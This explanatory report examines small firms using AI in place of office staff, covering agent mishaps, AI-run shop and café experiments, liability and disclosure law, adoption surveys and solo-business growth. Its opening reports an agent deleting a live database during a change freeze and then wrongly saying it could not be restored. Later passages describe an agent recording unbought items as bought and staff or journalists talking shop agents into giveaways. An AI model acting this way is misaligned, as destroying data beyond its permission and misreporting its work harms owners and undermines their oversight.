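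Some failures happen too quickly for a gradual return. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's agent had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore it. Mathews, in *Your AI Just Deleted Everything. Now What?*, describes a pattern over the past year of agents destroying the data of founders and small operators. An office worker might accidentally delete a customer list but would rarely delete the backup too. An owner can prevent the worst outcome by keeping a copy of the books and the customer list where the agent can't reach it.

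### How owners get into the news

Stories like these can't show how often an arrangement works. Suppose 1,000 owners try to run their offices with AI tools alone. A reporter who needs five success stories can find them whether 700 of the owners succeed or only 20 do. Owners who gave up after a month or went bankrupt are less likely to be written about.

Publicity also favours software businesses. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) uses Claire Vo's ChatPRD, a software product, as an example, and Nolan's most successful founder also sells software. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan that AI bills at lean startups can become comparable to the salaries they replace. He had watched business students try to build companies with AI agents, and found that nobody in the room knew enough to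 judge much of what the agents produced. Similarly, an experienced heating engineer can judge an AI tool's diagnosis of a fault but might not be able to judge a profit and loss account it prepares.

Headlines tend to make stronger claims as other outlets retell a story. Entrepreneur's article on Bell describes owners "overseeing" teams of AI agents. The title of Hill (2026), *Small Business Owners Are Replacing Entire Teams With AI*, goes further, but the summary below it describes founders managing teams of agents and doesn't mention human teams losing their jobs.

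Suppliers of these tools could provide the missing denominator, since a company that sells voice agents, for example, knows how many of its customers cancel within a year. If 80% of heating firms were still paying after twelve months, that would be better evidence than any number of interviews, although some of those firms might hardly use the tool.

### Shops run by an AI agent

In a few public experiments, AI has replaced the owner as well as the office staff. The first was a small shop in an office lunchroom at Anthropic in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, built the system and kept the fridge stocked, while a version of Claude chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in its first phase, partly because staff persuaded the agent to sell them tungsten cubes far below cost.

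For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent a customer database, the purchase cost of each item and a way to collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the agent's promises became realistic.

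Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the chief executive agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and sharing its weaknesses. An owner who uses one AI tool to check another can therefore expect it to miss many of the same errors.

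People still had to save the business from several mistakes. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also required the agent to ask a person before each purchase, so it never paid a supplier on its own.

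The customers were Anthropic's own employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick the shop, so it faced stranger requests than a village store would. But it had a captive market and people who stocked the shelves. Wall Street Journal reporters later tested a machine in their newsroom and got the agent to give away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sales were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 each before costs.

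#### From vending machines to a shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each managed by an AI agent. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes both as businesses without human decision-makers. Luna, the San Francisco agent, hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

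In August the agent recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had lost track of the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Because people intervened twice, the description "without human decision-makers" is too strong.

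The café's AI agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and handles hiring, stock and suppliers while baristas make the coffee. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* lists some of its early orders: 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 6,000 napkins, and 50 pounds of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. An owner who works in the business knows details like the missing stove and takes them into account without thinking about it.

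Sales have since fallen badly. Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 since mid-April, or about $220 a day. Less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, although much of the spending was on one-off set-up costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was logging fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the language model matched or exceeded the takings. Even at $10 a purchase, ten purchases would bring in less than half the earlier daily average.

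These losses don't prove that a person would have done better. New cafés often fail, the first customers came partly out of curiosity, and nobody ran a matching café with a human manager for comparison. The San Francisco shop had no customers when an SFGate reporter visited in September, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup behind it. Andon Labs gets attention from funny mistakes as well as success, so it has less reason than most firms to prevent mistakes.

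Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, says that agents do best in simple businesses and that people could hardly run the vending machines better. In a test for about 25 Fortune journalists, an agent given dozens of orders at once lost track of several, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. The work of a small service firm in a busy period looks more like that test than like running a vending machine, because many requests arrive at once.

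### Who answers for a mistake

An owner who hands work to an AI agent remains responsible for what the agent does. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, no jurisdiction treats an AI agent as a legal person, so the law attributes its actions to whoever uses it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* points out that the agent sends emails and makes purchases in the owner's name.

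The leading case on customer service is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said.

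The tribunal rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave him wrong information, and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on it. Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the website against another. He received C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

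The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning easily applies to a small firm. If the heating company's voice agent tells a customer that her warranty covers a new pump, and she orders the repair because of that, the owner will probably have to pay for the pump. The owner probably wouldn't have to honor an absurdly low quote, such as a new boiler for a dollar, because a customer couldn't reasonably rely on it.

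Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. Under such a cap, an owner who pays $250 a month could recover at most $3,000 of a $20,000 loss from a mishandled gas leak. Insurance may not cover the rest. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, so an owner should ask the insurer about this before an agent starts answering emergency calls.

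The same principle applies to tax. A US owner signs the return under penalty of perjury and is responsible for its contents, no matter who or what kept the books. Suppose a bookkeeping tool records $10,000 of the owner's private spending as business costs and the owner pays tax at 25%. The owner would owe $2,500 in unpaid tax, the usual 20% penalty for carelessness ($500), and interest.

An owner can often avoid the penalty by showing that they relied in good faith on a competent professional who had all the facts. Relying on software gives much weaker protection. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court held that tax software is only as good as the information entered into it. This is a reason to keep the outside bookkeeper for the year-end review even if a tool does the monthly work.

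### Telling callers that they are speaking to AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people can tell they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A dental practice in Dublin that rents a voice agent can therefore expect the supplier to build in an announcement, and should keep the announcement when rewriting the greeting.

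The US has no equivalent general rule for incoming calls, and state laws differ. Maine requires a clear notice when a chatbot, including one that speaks, could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Utah requires a business to disclose the AI when a customer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions in Utah must disclose it without being asked in sensitive conversations, such as those involving health or financial advice, so this requirement can affect a dentist or an accountant more than a plumber.

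Federal rules are stricter about outgoing calls. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so most such calls to mobile phones need the person's prior consent. The call must also identify the business at the start. A customer who gives a number when booking a repair has generally agreed to calls about that repair and its bill, but the Commission's rules require written consent for sales calls. The law allows damages of $500 a call, so an owner whose AI agent called 50 former customers without consent to offer a boiler service could owe $25,000.

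Disclosing that a caller is speaking to an AI seems to drive away fewer customers when the customer made the call. In the loan experiment by Luo and colleagues, purchases fell sharply when the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, but the lender was calling people who hadn't asked for anything. The Kent firm changed its greeting to identify the AI assistant in the first sentence, and Bullock reports that fewer callers hung up, but gives no numbers. People with a cold house mainly want an appointment. Kent is outside the EU, so the AI Act didn't require the change. The firm made it after a customer who noticed they were talking to a machine left a one-star review.

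## What small firms say they use AI for

Surveys, unlike interviews with successful owners, can show how many firms have handed office work to AI. The largest is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. Late in 2025 it added detailed questions about AI, which about 117,000 firms answered. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 22% expected to do so within six months. According to a WeWork analysis of the Census data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026), the share was 21.7% by July 2026, close to that forecast.

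Only about 10% of the firms replied, so the accuracy of the results depends on how closely those firms resemble the other 90%. The survey also covers only businesses with paid employees, so it can show whether the heating firm's competitors use AI but excludes owner-plus-AI firms.

### Size and type of firm

On June 14, 2026, 19.8% of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 38.5% of firms with 250 or more, according to a Federal Reserve analysis reported in Princeton Info's *Census Bureau*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller firms.

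Large firms would report more AI use even if employees at all firms were equally likely to use it, because they have more employees. If each person had a 5% chance of using AI in a way the firm would report, a firm of four would have a 19% chance of reporting use, and a firm of 20 would have a 64% chance. The actual rate rises much more slowly with firm size. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) finds more use among the smallest firms than their size alone would suggest. Many of them are young, and young firms tend to use AI more.

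ITIF's *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity* (2025) reports that 7% of firms with one to four employees used AI in February 2025, second only to the largest firms at 11%. By August 2026, larger firms were steadily more likely to use AI, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* (2026). Between those dates, the Census Bureau changed its question to count AI used in internal departments. Large firms have more of these departments, so the smallest firms may not have fallen as far behind as the figures suggest.

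The type of business matters about as much as its size. In May 2026 the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. A small accounting office belongs to professional services, where Allen puts the rate at about 33% at the end of 2025. That sector also includes law firms, advertising agencies and computer services companies, and the published data don't separate them. Health care, which includes dental practices, has a lower rate than finance or professional services.

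### Marketing first, bookkeeping far behind

Firms in the Census survey could name more than one function. Among those that used AI, the most common uses were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%), and IT (41%). Customer service and finance were also among the 15 functions listed, so at most 41% used it for each. Only 18% of firms used AI, so about 9% of employer firms used it for sales and marketing, and at most about 7% each for customer service and finance.

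The small-business association NFIB found a similar order in March 2025, when it asked owners where they were using AI or planned to. Communications such as emails and documents accounted for 29%, marketing for 27%, customer service for 9% and accounting for 4%. The percentages for all uses add up to exactly 100, so they are probably shares of all answers or each owner's main use. The 27% for marketing therefore can't be compared with the 52% in the Census survey. The sample included only about 125 owners who used AI, so 4% is roughly five of them.

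Using AI for bookkeeping is probably more common than either survey implies. Among NFIB's AI users, 44% said the AI had come with products they already had, and an owner whose accounting program sorts bank transactions may not think of that as using AI. But that can't be the only reason for the low figures. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that clerical and administrative workers stand out for using generative AI less than their exposure scores predict, and suggests that they may have modest technology skills. Across occupations, exposure scores account for 5% to 53% of the variation in use, depending on which score is used.

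Most AI use recorded in surveys is for help with writing and research. Bonney and colleagues report that workers most commonly use generative AI for writing or editing (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). In the heating firm, that would be the office worker using AI to tidy up a letter to a late payer, not software answering the phone. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, so some employees use it without their firm having adopted it.

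Many of these users spend little time with AI. Allen describes a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which 35% of executives said they used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. In a separate household survey, 41% of workers had used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Even if a chatbot doubles the user's speed, using it for an hour a week is unlikely to replace a 24-hour-a-week office job.

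### Effects on staff

Among firms in the Census survey that reported effects on tasks, 66% said AI only augmented their workers' tasks. Another 25% said it augmented tasks and also replaced some, created new ones or both, and 9% reported no augmentation. Among firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

AI-related job cuts occurred in 2% of firms, which could mean 2% of all firms or 2% of those using AI. TechInformed's *Small businesses report AI related changes to roles and workload* takes it to mean all firms, which would be about 11% of AI users if only users made such cuts. A 2% share of AI users fits better with answers to the first AI questions the Bureau added to the survey, two years earlier. In those answers, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that about 27% of AI users had replaced worker tasks and about 5% had seen any change in employment.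 AI users expected that 5% to reach about 12%. If the 2% refers to AI users, and as many of them added staff as cut staff, only about 4% have seen a change, so firms seem to have overestimated how soon AI would affect their payroll.

Most small firms haven't yet used AI in the way that seems most likely to lead to job cuts. Bonney and colleagues found that cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to cuts once those two factors were taken into account. The theory of bundled tasks would predict this. Among AI-using firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The link with job cuts is only a correlation, and a firm that was already cutting costs might both reorganise around AI and dismiss people.

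NFIB's often-quoted finding that 98% of AI users had no change in headcount comes from the same 125 or so owners. Only two or three of them reported a change, and with so few respondents the true share with a change could be as high as 6% or 7%.

*Ipsos and U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation Survey Questionnaire* (Fwu and Cosar, 2026) reports that 65% of small employers using AI said it had influenced hiring and personnel decisions. This seems to contradict the points above, but "influenced" is broad enough to include both an owner who looked for a bookkeeper familiar with AI tools and one who decided not to replace a receptionist. The survey covered 750 owners of firms with up to 500 employees, so many of the firms may have been much larger than a plumbing company.

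The same survey has better evidence on what happens to the time AI saves. Among employers who said AI had mostly improved speed or quality, 65% said employees used the gain to produce more or better work, 56% mentioned learning, planning or reviewing, 36% said it helped staff avoid overtime, and 30% mentioned breaks and personal tasks. So unless a firm used to pay overtime, its wage bill stays about the same and the return comes from extra work. These owners judged that extra work without measuring it.

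Executives expect larger effects in future. In a survey described in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, about 90% of firms said AI had not affected their employment over the past three years, but only about 60% expected no effect over the next three. Around 15% expected a reduction of less than 5%, and about 5% expected a larger one. In a firm of five, losing one person is a 20% cut, so the heating firm could make a reduction of less than 5% only by cutting hours.

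Self-reported cuts also miss people a firm never hired, while the payroll evidence on young workers suggests that any early effect is on hiring.

### What tax advisers did when told their clerks were replaceable

Owners might keep their staff only because they underestimate what software can do. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested this on German tax advisers, whose firms resemble small accounting offices. They emailed the advisers on Germany's official register between November 2024 and April 2025 and analysed 1,736 responses. The median firm had nine employees.

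The experiment had three steps:

1. Each adviser estimated what share of the core tasks in four jobs software could already do.
2. A random three-quarters of the advisers then saw their estimates next to expert ratings for two or all four of the jobs. The rest saw only their own estimates.
3. All of them could revise their estimates, and then answered questions about hiring, dismissals, wages, revenue and profit.

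The expert ratings came from a research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. They were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Nearly all the advisers (99.3%) had underestimated the rating for clerks. Advisers who saw all four ratings raised their estimate for clerks by an average of 13 percentage points.

The new information didn't detectably change the advisers' plans to hire and dismiss staff over the next three years, or the number of vacancies they advertised. It raised expected revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points and expected profit growth by 2.6, but expected wage growth by only 0.3. German rules fix the fees for many standard tax services, so an office gains from a faster clerk mainly by serving more clients. Clerks were also hard to find, with more than 3.5 vacancies for each unemployed clerk in 2023, so an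 adviser who dismissed one would have struggled to find a replacement.

The 100% rating also covers only a clerk's listed core tasks. When asked why they still hired clerks, many advisers said that tax advice is a people business and that clients want personal explanations and confidentiality. Some clients still bring in a year's receipts in a shoebox.

The result applies better to an accounting office than to a heating firm. A tax clerk's work brings in fees, so the office can sell any hour that software saves. The heating firm's office worker doesn't bill for her time, and its technicians limit how many repairs it can sell, so its owner has more reason to cut her hours. The advisers also received information rather than a working tool, and more than two-thirds of the firms with up to three employees said they never used generative AI. Among firms that already used AI regularly, the information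 reduced plans both to dismiss staff and to hire them. If those firms follow their plans, AI could slow their staff growth without anyone losing a job.

### Owners with no employees

Using bank records, JPMorganChase found that firms with employees took up paid AI services at nearly twice the rate of firms without them. If working alone usually meant using AI in place of staff, the rate should be higher among firms without employees. Even allowing for free chatbots and sideline businesses, the gap suggests that the typical one-person business isn't an owner-plus-AI firm.

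Among small businesses that started in 2025, 10% had paid for AI within six months. Those that started in 2019 took more than six years to reach that share. Far fewer AI services were on sale in 2019, so the gap isn't due to attitude alone.

The payroll company Gusto surveyed 1,051 people who had recently started businesses and found that 60% used AI to help launch their business in 2025, double the rate two years earlier (Terrazas, 2026, *2026 New Business Formation*). Half said it made the process significantly faster or cheaper, but only 3% said they probably wouldn't have started without it. Of those who used AI, 75% used it to develop business ideas and 53% for administrative or legal tasks. These are mostly one-off jobs, such as drafting terms for customers, which a founder might once have paid a lawyer to do or skipped.

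AI was less common once the businesses were running. In 2025, 44% used it in their operations, up from 21% in 2023. Use was 56% in professional services and didn't grow in personal services. Owners who didn't plan to hire ranked AI low among their reasons, below uncertain demand and productivity gains from other technology. Gusto sells payroll software, so if it surveyed its own customers, the sample would include few owners who never intend to hire.

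Nearly a third of nonemployer firms planned to hire within a year, according to Fed Small Business, but fewer probably will. Nonemployer firms were less likely than employer firms to be profitable but more optimistic about future revenue, and they may drop hiring plans that depend on that revenue if it falls short. The 5,027 nonemployer firms in the survey were also a convenience sample, which the Federal Reserve Banks recruited through partner organisations instead of selecting firms at random.

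Over the previous year, 38% of the nonemployer firms had used contract workers, some of whom may have done office work.

### Why other surveys report much higher use

Estimates of the share of US businesses using AI depend heavily on who asks and how. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and in September 10% said yes. In November it changed that phrase to "any of its business functions", and the share was 17.3%, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation. If the heating firm had used a chatbot only to write an advertisement, the correct answer would have been no in September and yes in November.

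Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* criticised the bureau's old question for leaving out finance, sales and customer service, and for using vague economic language. Ramp, which sells finance software, estimates from business spending that 46.6% of businesses use AI. The next table compares these figures with others.

| Figure | Who counts | What counts as use | Reported by |
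|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Firms with employees, September 2025 | Producing goods or services in the past two weeks | Goldschlag |
| 17.3% | Firms with employees, November 2025 | Any business function in the past two weeks | Goldschlag |
| 24% | 521 members of a trade association, March 2025 | Current use of tools such as ChatGPT, Grammarly or Canva | NFIB |
| 41% | Workers, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | Allen |
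| 46.6% | Businesses in Ramp's spending data | Paying for AI | Ramp |
| 60% | 1,051 new business owners, 2025 | Any help in launching the business | Terrazas |
| 78% | Firms weighted by their number of employees, November 2025 | Any use, according to a senior executive | Allen |

Weighting firms by their number of employees probably accounts for much of the gap between 17.3% and 78%. Suppose a town has nine firms with four employees each and one with 400, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 10% of the firms use AI, but 92% of the workers are at a firm that uses it. Allen reports a similar imbalance across the US, where about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees and the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half the workforce. The same weighting raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%. The unweighted figure is more useful to a plumber who wants to know what other small firms are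 doing.

The results also depend on which firms are sampled. Ramp's data cover businesses that buy its finance software, and those businesses are probably more willing than most to pay for AI. Trade associations survey their members, and few respond. NFIB emailed 20,000 owners and received 521 completed surveys, a rate of 2.6%. Owners interested in technology may be more likely to finish a technology survey.

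The period a question covers can also change the answer. If the heating firm's office worker uses a chatbot once every four weeks, there is about a 50% chance that she used it in the last two. A survey that asks whether the firm has ever tried AI would always count the firm. JPMorganChase calls a business an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, and a user only if it paid during the period in question. An owner who tried a voice agent for one month in 2024 and cancelled it is still an adopter, so the number of adopters can only rise, even if most owners cancel.

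Finally, the answer can depend on who fills in the form. About 10% to 11% of Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI, and an executive may feel pressure to report that it does. Allen thinks both could affect the results, but probably less than sampling does. In a firm of five, the owner usually knows what the office worker does, but may not know that the booking software has added an AI feature. The Federal Reserve Banks' survey of small firms tells respondents to count such features, so an owner could answer yes there and no to the Census Bureau even if nothing in the office had changed.

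## Whether one-person firms are multiplying because of AI

The Census Bureau's AI survey covers only businesses with employees, so it can't show whether one-person firms are becoming more common. Other US data can show this but don't record whether an owner uses AI, so researchers have to infer AI's part in the growth by comparing sectors, occupations or places.

### Counting businesses without staff

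A US business must have a tax number, the Employer Identification Number, before it can hire anyone. Davis points out in the Hoover Institution interview that an owner without staff also needs one to get business insurance, borrow in the firm's name or form a limited liability company. The Census Bureau publishes monthly counts of applications by sector and uses a statistical model to flag the likely employers. According to *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), a post from the payments company Stripe's research team, the flag means the business seems likely to hire within two years. Researchers subtract the flagged applications from the total to get the nonemployer-type applications.

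This subtraction misclassifies some one-person firms because the model flags corporations and specialty trades as likely employers even when the founder has no plans to hire. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that solo founders set up 63% of the C corporations, the usual legal form for technology startups, created through Stripe's company formation service in the second quarter of 2026. The model would flag most of those companies.

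Nonemployer Statistics, an annual count that the Census Bureau makes from tax returns, is the slower source. Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story* gives 30,427,808 nonemployer businesses in 2023, up from 29,811,495 in 2022. The Census Bureau released the 2022 count in December 2024, according to its *Census Bureau Releases 2022 Nonemployer Statistics* (2024), and the 2023 count in May 2025. A search found no count for 2024. At that pace, the 2026 count will come out in 2028.

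The Current Population Survey produces data sooner because its interviewers ask people in about 60,000 households every month whether they are self-employed and whether they have paid employees.

| Source | What it counts | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-number applications | Requests to the tax authority | Weeks | Many applicants never trade, and many one-person businesses never apply |
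| Nonemployer Statistics | Businesses with receipts and no payroll | 17 to 24 months | Stops at 2023 |
| Current Population Survey | People who say they work for themselves without employees | Weeks | Few respondents in any one occupation |

The gaps between these sources are large. Goetz, Hyatt and colleagues (2025), in *Business owners and the self-employed*, used tax records to follow nonemployer businesses and their owners over time. They found that 68.4% of the businesses in 2019 were sole proprietorships that filed under the owner's Social Security number and had no tax number of their own, so applications miss them completely. They also counted about 33 million people with some self-employment income in 2019, while the household survey found 15.3 million self-employed people that March. Most of the 33 million also had a wage job, and a survey about people's work can easily miss a sideline.

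### Growth since 2024

Palagashvili presented the most direct comparison to the Senate subcommittee in July 2026. She used the Census Bureau's AI survey to identify the sectors where firms use AI most (professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance) and compared them with construction and wholesale trade. Nonemployer-type applications in the two groups moved roughly in parallel from 2015, including during the pandemic boom, until they separated in 2024, mostly in the second half of the year.

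| Measure | Period | More exposed to AI | Less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonemployer-type applications, by sector | Early 2024 to early 2026 | +26.8% | −0.4% |
| Likely-employer applications, by sector | Early 2024 to early 2026 | −6.4% | – |
| Solo self-employed people, by sector | After 2024 | +7.9% | −2.1% |
| Solo self-employed people, ten most and ten least exposed occupations | 2022–23 average to 2025 | +20% | About unchanged |

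In the interview, Davis called the results from the two sources similar in size, but applications measure new entrants, while self-employment measures people already working. Suppose a town has 100 one-person firms, and each year 29 open and 26 close. (Goetz and colleagues found that 26.1% of sole proprietors with a tax number had stopped or gone inactive a year later.) If openings rise by 27%, to about 37, the town gains 11 firms a year instead of three. A 27% rise in applications could therefore produce a much smaller rise in the number of solo workers, and the 7.9% is about what one would expect. The two sources support each other because they use separate data and move in the same direction.

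Among management analysts, the occupation closest to consulting, the share working alone for themselves rose from 5.6% in 2022–23 to 7.0% in early 2026, while total employment in the occupation kept growing. This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the survey includes few management analysts. With roughly 160 million people in work and 60,000 households in the survey, each worker interviewed represents about 2,700 people. If there are a million management analysts, a month's sample includes about 370 of them, and the number working alone for themselves rose from about 21 to 26. Averaging over several months steadies the figure, but the survey returns to many of the same households, so each extra month adds less information than a fresh sample would. The rise across ten occupations is more reliable than the rise in any one of them.

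Nasdaq's economists found a similar rise in the same application data. They report that applications have grown more than 20% since early 2025, a figure that covers every sector and starts a year later than Palagashvili's. In *The One-Person Business Boom* (Praissman and Normyle, 2026), a podcast interview, Nasdaq's Michael Normyle says that almost all of the growth comes from one-person businesses. He says Americans now file about 90,000 more business applications a month than in early 2025, compared with 60,000 more a few months ago.

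Axios reports that industries with high AI adoption account for nearly half of the growth in solo applications. Whether they grew unusually fast depends on their earlier share of solo applications. If they already had 45% of the total, they grew at about the same rate as other industries, and if they had 25%, they grew much faster. More than half of the growth came from industries where AI is less common. Even if AI caused all the growth in the high-adoption industries, it would account for at most 45,000 extra applications a month, or 540,000 a year, in an economy with 160 million employees. Many of those applicants will also have a wage job or never start trading.

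The data on applications from likely employers are less consistent. Nasdaq and Stripe both describe these applications as roughly stable, but Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America Institute finding that they were 15.1% higher in January 2026 than a year before, while applications that stated plans to hire fell by 4.4%. Monthly figures are noisy, which may explain the split. It would also make sense if more people were setting up companies alone, because the Census model flags corporations as likely employers whether or not the founder means to hire. For that reason, applicants' own hiring plans are the better guide.

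### Rival explanations

One-person businesses were multiplying long before ChatGPT. Between 2000 and 2021 the number of US nonemployer businesses grew by 72%, from 16.5 million to 28.5 million, or about 2.6% a year, according to the agricultural economics magazine Choices. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* gives an average of 2.7% for 2012 to 2023 and only 2.1% for 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Taxi and limousine services, the category that includes ride-hailing drivers, added nearly 122,000 businesses that year, about a fifth of the total increase.

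So the official count shows no AI effect up to the end of 2023. This doesn't contradict Palagashvili, whose two groups diverged only after that, but it means nobody has yet confirmed the rise since 2024 with tax returns.

#### A new income cutoff

The count also changed in 2022 for a reason unrelated to AI or the economy. The Census Bureau excludes a business from the nonemployer figures if its receipts exceed a cutoff for its industry, because it assumes the business must have staff. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, officials had noticed solo operators in some sectors earning a great deal without hiring, so in 2022 they raised the cutoffs, and the number of high-earning nonemployers jumped.

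The U.S. Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology* advises against reading several years of the figures as a time series, partly because the revenue cutoffs for inclusion can change. For example, if the cutoff for consulting rose from $1 million in 2021 to $1.5 million in 2022, a consultant working alone who took in $1.2 million each year would be counted only in 2022, although her business hadn't changed. The bureau's own article on nonemployer growth still compares the figures across years, and reports a 4.7% rise for 2022.

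Few one-person firms earn enough for the cutoff to matter, so it probably added little to their total number. It matters much more for claims that solo owners are earning more than they used to. It can't explain the split that Palagashvili found, because neither the application data nor the household survey uses the cutoffs.

#### Remote work and a weak job market

Davis mainly objects that the sectors most exposed to AI are often the ones where working from home took off. Once clients got used to dealing with consultants by video, leaving a firm to work alone became easier, with or without AI. Palagashvili agrees that she can't rule this out and suggests AI may have been a second push toward working alone, after the pandemic.

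The timing suggests that remote work is not the whole explanation, because working from home jumped in 2020 and the two groups of sectors then moved together for more than three years. A delayed effect is still plausible, for example if being called back to the office in 2024 and 2025 prompted some employees to go independent. The date of the split is not strong evidence for AI either. Normyle ties early 2025 to better models and to coding tools that can work on their own for long periods, but AI companies have released important models so often that almost any starting date would be close to a release.

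Normyle also mentions the weak job market. A marketing manager who has looked for work for six months may register a business to bring in some income, and office workers in the exposed sectors have had more trouble finding jobs than they did a few years ago. AI could contribute to this by making employers less willing to hire, but then the new business would exist because AI had removed a job, not because AI had replaced the team its owner would otherwise have needed. US household surveys don't ask why someone became self-employed, so their data can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

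#### Sellers who were already trading

Axios reports that some of the rise comes from tax changes that pushed people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register formally. Someone who has sold on Etsy for five years then counts as a new application. Existing businesses also register without any change in the law. Goetz and colleagues found that 2.1% of sole proprietors got a tax number from one year to the next and remained sole proprietors. That is roughly half a million existing businesses a year, a noticeable part of the 5.6 million applications filed in 2025. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* attributes that total to Citadel Securities.

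The tax explanation applies more to Nasdaq's figure than to Palagashvili's, because Nasdaq's total includes retail, where most online sellers belong, and she left retail out of both her groups.

#### Applications that never become businesses

Applications to start businesses can easily mislead, as the pandemic showed. In 2020 the US government offered small firms forgivable loans that required little more than a tax number, and these applications soared, especially from firms unlikely to hire. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that no comparable subsidy exists now, and they offer further evidence that recent applicants are serious.

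Among businesses that joined Stripe in 2025, the share that reached $1 million in revenue within a year was about 30% higher than among those that joined in 2023. That share should have fallen if idle businesses made up more of the newcomers. However, this argument applies only to businesses that sign up with Stripe, which leaves out people who apply for a tax number and lose interest before taking any payments. Stripe also can't tell its solo customers from those with staff, and it earns money when people start businesses online.

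Tedeschi and colleagues also find that registrations abroad have risen since 2017, by roughly 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France, with growth clearly accelerating in 2025. This makes a purely American cause, such as the tax change, less likely to be the main one. But much of the growth came before ChatGPT was released, so remote work and online platforms could explain it about as well as AI.

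Palagashvili has proposed that the Census Bureau match applications to its Nonemployer Statistics to see which applicants went into business without employees. The Bureau already matches applications to its records of employers to see which applicants hired. In the interview, she said that an economist at the Economic Innovation Group had found the two series moving closely together in past years, but that finding doesn't cover the period since 2024.

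#### The comparison group

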